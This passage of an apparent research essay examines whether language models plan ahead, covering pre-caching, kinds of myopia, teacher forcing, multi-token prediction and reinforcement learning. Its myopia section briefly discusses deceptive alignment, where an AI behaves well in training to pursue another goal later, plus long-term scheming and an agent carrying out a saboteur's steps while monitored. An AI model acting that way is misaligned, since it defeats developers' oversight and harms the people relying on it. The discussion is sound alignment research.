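Caspar Oesterheld made the same point in a comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic*. Suppose a model reads $x$, predicts $z_1$ and then predicts $z_2$, and one of its components is trained only to predict $z_1$. If predicting $z_1$ requires predicting $z_2$, training will still teach that component to predict $z_2$.

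Pre-caching and backward planning are therefore separate properties. Pre-caching concerns why a model learned to compute something, while backward planning concerns what a representation does to the text. All four combinations are possible:

| | No backward planning | Backward planning |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-caching | A model counts 0, 2, 4, 6 by adding two to the last number | A model expects "accountant" and so writes "an" |
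| Pre-caching | A model stores the sine of each number in case a later sum needs it | A model stores "rabbit" at the line break, where it doesn't help predict "His", and later uses it to choose "like a starving" |

The sine task shows why pre-caching isn't enough for planning. The model prepares for later answers, but its inputs are random numbers, so none of its answers can lead to a later one.

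The "rabbit" case belongs in the last cell only if the model learned to store the word because it would be useful later. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to fit, since suppressing the "rabbit" feature left the words "His hunger was" unchanged. But nobody has traced the training signal that produced this feature, and it could have come from circuit sharing instead.

In principle, a myopic model could even plan a rhyme. Guessing the rhyme makes each word of a poet's line slightly easier to predict, so the model could learn to guess it afresh at every position. It wouldn't learn to do difficult work early just to store the result for later. It would have to work out its plan within one forward pass, helped by whatever information earlier positions had computed for their own predictions.

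### Forecasting a plan or making one

One could object that the model is only predicting a writer's plan. A reader of a crime novel may guess that the butler is about to poison the tea, and so expect the next page to mention a cup, without having a plan of their own. On this view, the "accountant" feature is a guess about how somebody else's sentence will continue.

That fairly describes a model reading an existing text, but when the model generates text, there is no other writer whose sentence it could be guessing. The forecast makes "an" more likely, the program adds "an" to the text, and the sentence now needs a noun such as "accountant". A different forecast would have produced a different sentence. The forward and backward conditions require only that a representation have these effects, so a forecast that steers the model's own text can meet both.

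It is hard to tell planning from ordinary prediction by looking at behaviour. *Steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models*, a forum post, discusses experiments on whether models steer away from certain kinds of text. A commenter pointed out that an ordinary predictor would do the same if its prompt described a dialogue in which the AI never says anything offensive. An opening that often leads to offensive replies would fit that description poorly, so the predictor would give it a lower probability.

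The goal behind a plan could belong to the model or to a person the model is predicting. In *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023), the forum writer janus argues that a model predicting a power-seeking person will predict actions that gain power for that person, not for the model. If so, the goal can change with the prompt. A system with its own goal would pursue it across many prompts, which makes long-term scheming possible.

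The difference matters much less to someone monitoring an AI agent during a single task. If the agent forecasts what a saboteur would do and its software carries out each step, the damage is the same as if the agent had wanted it.

### What alignment researchers mean by myopia

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, usually use "myopia" to mean that a system doesn't act for the sake of later effects, not to mean a way of blocking gradients. They care about myopia because they worry about deception, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue another goal afterwards. Such a system gives up something now to gain more later, which a myopic system supposedly wouldn't do.

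In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger (2021) describe a system whose only goal is to imitate a person well at the present step. It would never give someone a simple plan just because a person following a simple plan is easier to imitate. They distinguish this "myopic cognition" from myopic training, which might produce it but doesn't guarantee it.

They also show that an agent that cares only about the present episode may still act as if it cared about the next one. In their toy example, pressing a button gives an agent a reward of 1 in this episode and a penalty of 10 in the next. A myopic agent should press it. But suppose the agent expects its predecessor to have reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and it has already inherited the penalty. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained, which leaves it better off by 9. An agent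 that reasons this way doesn't press the button.

janus separates three meanings of myopia that discussions often mix up:

| Kind of myopia | What the system doesn't do | Does pretraining encourage it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive myopia | Consider the future | No, because considering the future helps predict the next token |
| Value myopia | Give up accuracy now for accuracy later | No, because later losses adjust earlier computation through attention |
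| Consequence-blindness | Choose an output for its effects | Yes, as long as the training text doesn't depend on the model's outputs |

Chess illustrates the first row. To predict a strong player's next move, a model may have to work out how the opponent would reply, even though its training doesn't reward winning.

The myopic training that Wu and colleagues used changes only the second row. janus reports informal experiments with a similar method on models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The method reduced performance minimally in the smallest model and more in larger ones. There are no published numbers, and janus warns against treating the experiments as strong evidence. The experiments also measured only performance, not whether the models planned.

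Consequence-blindness, which means not choosing words for their effects on later text, is the property that matters most for deception, but a model that has it can still plan. When such a model gives "an" a higher probability because "accountant" is likely to follow, it uses the expected later word as evidence about the present one. It doesn't choose "an" to bring about "accountant", even though that is the result.

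### How teacher forcing can hide the need to plan

Training can reward planning without teaching it. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) demonstrates this with a path-finding puzzle. Several separate paths leave a starting point, and only one reaches the goal. The model receives a shuffled list of connections, followed by the start and the goal, and has to write the correct path.

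Suppose the start is 4, the goal is 7 and the connections are 8→7, 4→6, 1→8, 3→2, 4→1 and 6→3. The answer is 4, 1, 8, 7. An easy way to find it is to work backwards: 7 comes from 8, 8 comes from 1, and 1 comes from 4.

Under teacher forcing, however, the model is given the correct earlier points while it learns to predict the next one. To predict 8, it is given 1 and only needs to find the connection that leaves 1. It can get from 8 to 7 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its trainer.

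The cheat doesn't help with the first step, where the model has to choose between 1 and 6. This is the only step where it needs to use the goal, so only this token can train it to work backwards. Learning part of the chain of look-ups may not improve its guess at all. The trained model therefore picks a path at random and follows it perfectly. With two paths, it reaches the goal about half the time.

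Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish this from the more familiar complaint that small errors add up. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of tokens, it has about an 87% chance of making at least one in 200 tokens. But such a model may have learned a good plan and made errors only in carrying it out, whereas the model in the path puzzle never learned to find the path.

The model loses the first step because it doesn't learn how to work back from 7, even though myopic training would reward it for doing so, since the correct choice, 1, is the next token. The "accountant" case is probably easier to learn because the model gets a lot of separate practice at predicting professions from descriptions in its training text. The same weights run at every position, so the model can use that ability when choosing the article.

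Later work has narrowed the claim. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that the remedy Bachmann and Nagarajan tried, hiding the earlier answer tokens during training, didn't work consistently. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) notes that standard models can represent a solution, but leaves open whether they can learn it with teacher forcing.

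The most informative reply, *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), changes the puzzle so that the path branches at every intermediate point and the previous point no longer reveals the next one. Models with ordinary next-token training then began to learn the task, and their accuracy rose with more data and more parameters. So teacher forcing harms planning when the earlier part of the answer makes the rest easy, but it doesn't prevent planning in general.

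In human writing, the first line of a couplet reveals much about the rhyme of the second, but a model can predict "an" rather than "a" only by guessing the noun that follows. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing weakens the pressure to plan even when predicting the article, because the training text supplies "an" whether or not the model predicted it. A wrong prediction therefore doesn't make the noun harder to predict, but it still increases the training loss on the article.

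### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction asks the model for several future tokens at each position. In the version that Huang and colleagues studied, one shared network feeds $k$ output heads, and head $m$ predicts the token $m$ steps ahead:

$$\text{loss}_i = -\frac{\log p_1(x_{i+1}) + \log p_2(x_{i+2}) + \dots + \log p_k(x_{i+k})}{k}$$

Here $p_m$ is the probability that head $m$ assigns to the true token, given the text up to position $i$. Training lowers the average of this loss over all positions.

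With $k=1$, this is ordinary next-token training. After training, the model uses only the first head to generate one token at a time, as usual.

On the original puzzle with two paths of five points, adding one extra token ($k=2$) raised accuracy from 50% to 100% with half a million training examples. Huang and colleagues also tried Countdown, where the task is to combine given numbers to reach a target, and 3-SAT, where the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions.

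| Task | Next token only | 2 tokens | 4 tokens | 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 60.3% | 60.4% | 62.1% | 64.9% |
| 3-SAT | 10.4% | 28.2% | 63.1% | 87.5% |

The gain on Countdown is small, so the benefit clearly depends on the task.

To find out how the extra token helps, they analysed a simplified transformer with two layers of attention. One of their prompts lists the connections 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, then the goal 0 and the start 3. The model has to choose 6 as the next point. In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it, so the last position receives the goal, 0. In the second layer, the last position attends to the other 0, in the connection 6→0. The first layer has already copied the preceding 6 to that position, and the model outputs 6.

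The second head makes this easier to learn. Its target is the goal, which in these prompts always comes directly before the start, so it trains the first layer to attend one position back. The correct next point is never in that position, and Huang and colleagues prove that next-token training in the same setup initially pushes the first layer away from attending there.

The proof depends on a convenient setup in which the second head reads directly from the first layer and the goal is always next to the start. However, similar attention patterns also appeared in an ordinary eight-layer transformer with larger puzzles. This is good evidence that the training objective affects whether a model learns to work back from a goal. It isn't a complete case of latent planning, because the prompt supplies the goal.

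Other results are less clear. Training to predict two tokens helped with long route puzzles in the work of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, but not with short ones. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) warns that a model can do better on such tasks by learning shortcuts that ignore the underlying rules.

*Thinking into the Future* (2026) extends the idea by having a model run its activations several steps ahead before it outputs a token. This improved results on structured tasks such as Sudoku, but better answers alone don't show that a particular later token influenced an earlier one.

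Multi-token prediction also changes how we should interpret probes. The extra heads are probes for later tokens, and training adjusts the whole network to make them succeed. We should therefore expect later tokens to be readable from the network, whether or not the model uses them to choose the next word. Huang and colleagues name DeepSeek-V3 among the leading models trained this way, so the problem isn't confined to small experiments.

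### Reinforcement learning on whole responses

Reinforcement learning changes the third row of the myopia table, because the model now learns from text that it wrote itself. In the simplest version, called policy gradient, the model writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ and gets a reward $R(y)$. Training then follows

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(y) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

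Every token in the response shares the same reward. If a couplet fails to rhyme, the last words of both lines get a lower reward. A commenter on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* concluded that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was no longer consequence-blind, because its training rewarded the result of its written reasoning.

This suggests a way to distinguish forecasting from choosing words for their later effects. Poets might easily rhyme a word that a particular model can't. A model that only forecasts would still end first lines with that word about as often as poets do, whereas a model rewarded for successful couplets should learn to avoid the word because using it makes the couplet fail.

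Most deployed chatbots have had some training on whole responses, so they aren't pure next-token predictors. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models may face more pressure to plan when their training penalizes the results of poor planning. That is plausible, but a reward for the final result doesn't specify how to plan. In the path puzzle, a model that guesses between two paths would get the reward half the time, and the reward would still depend on one difficult choice.

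The available evidence reveals little about latent planning. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) is a theoretical analysis of why reinforcement learning does better at planning tasks than fine-tuning on example answers, but a model can produce good plans by writing out steps rather than by latent planning. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the reasoning strengthened by reinforcement learning mostly corresponds to patterns already in the base model, and that the main changes occur at a small number of critical tokens. If the same is true of latent planning, reinforcement learning would make a model use abilities it had already acquired from predicting text.

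The most direct comparisons are between base and instruction-tuned models. Tuning helped Qwen-3 on one agreement task and slightly hurt it on another. Nainani and colleagues found signs of planning in Gemma 2 2B both before and after tuning. Neither comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. A proper test would start from one base model, train one copy on example responses and another on rewards for the same tasks, and then edit early representations of later words in both.

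### The experiment still to be done

According to the two-by-two table, a myopically trained model can plan backwards, but none of the myopic training studies described above tested this. Wu and colleagues measured loss and accuracy, and Rofin and colleagues probed their models for grammar and position in a story.

A small model trained on ordinary text would be a poor choice for the test, since among the Qwen-3 models only the 14-billion-parameter one reliably wrote "an" when it should have. An artificial language would make the task easier. Each sentence could describe an object and then name it, with one of two markers before the name. Each marker would go with half the names, so always guessing the same one would do no better than chance.

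Researchers could train one model normally and one myopically, then edit each model's early representation of the name and see whether the marker changed to match. In a harder version, choosing the marker would take more steps of computation than one forward pass allows, so the model would have to start several tokens earlier, when that work wouldn't help predict the next token. If pre-caching and backward planning are separate, the myopic model should pass the first test and fail the second.
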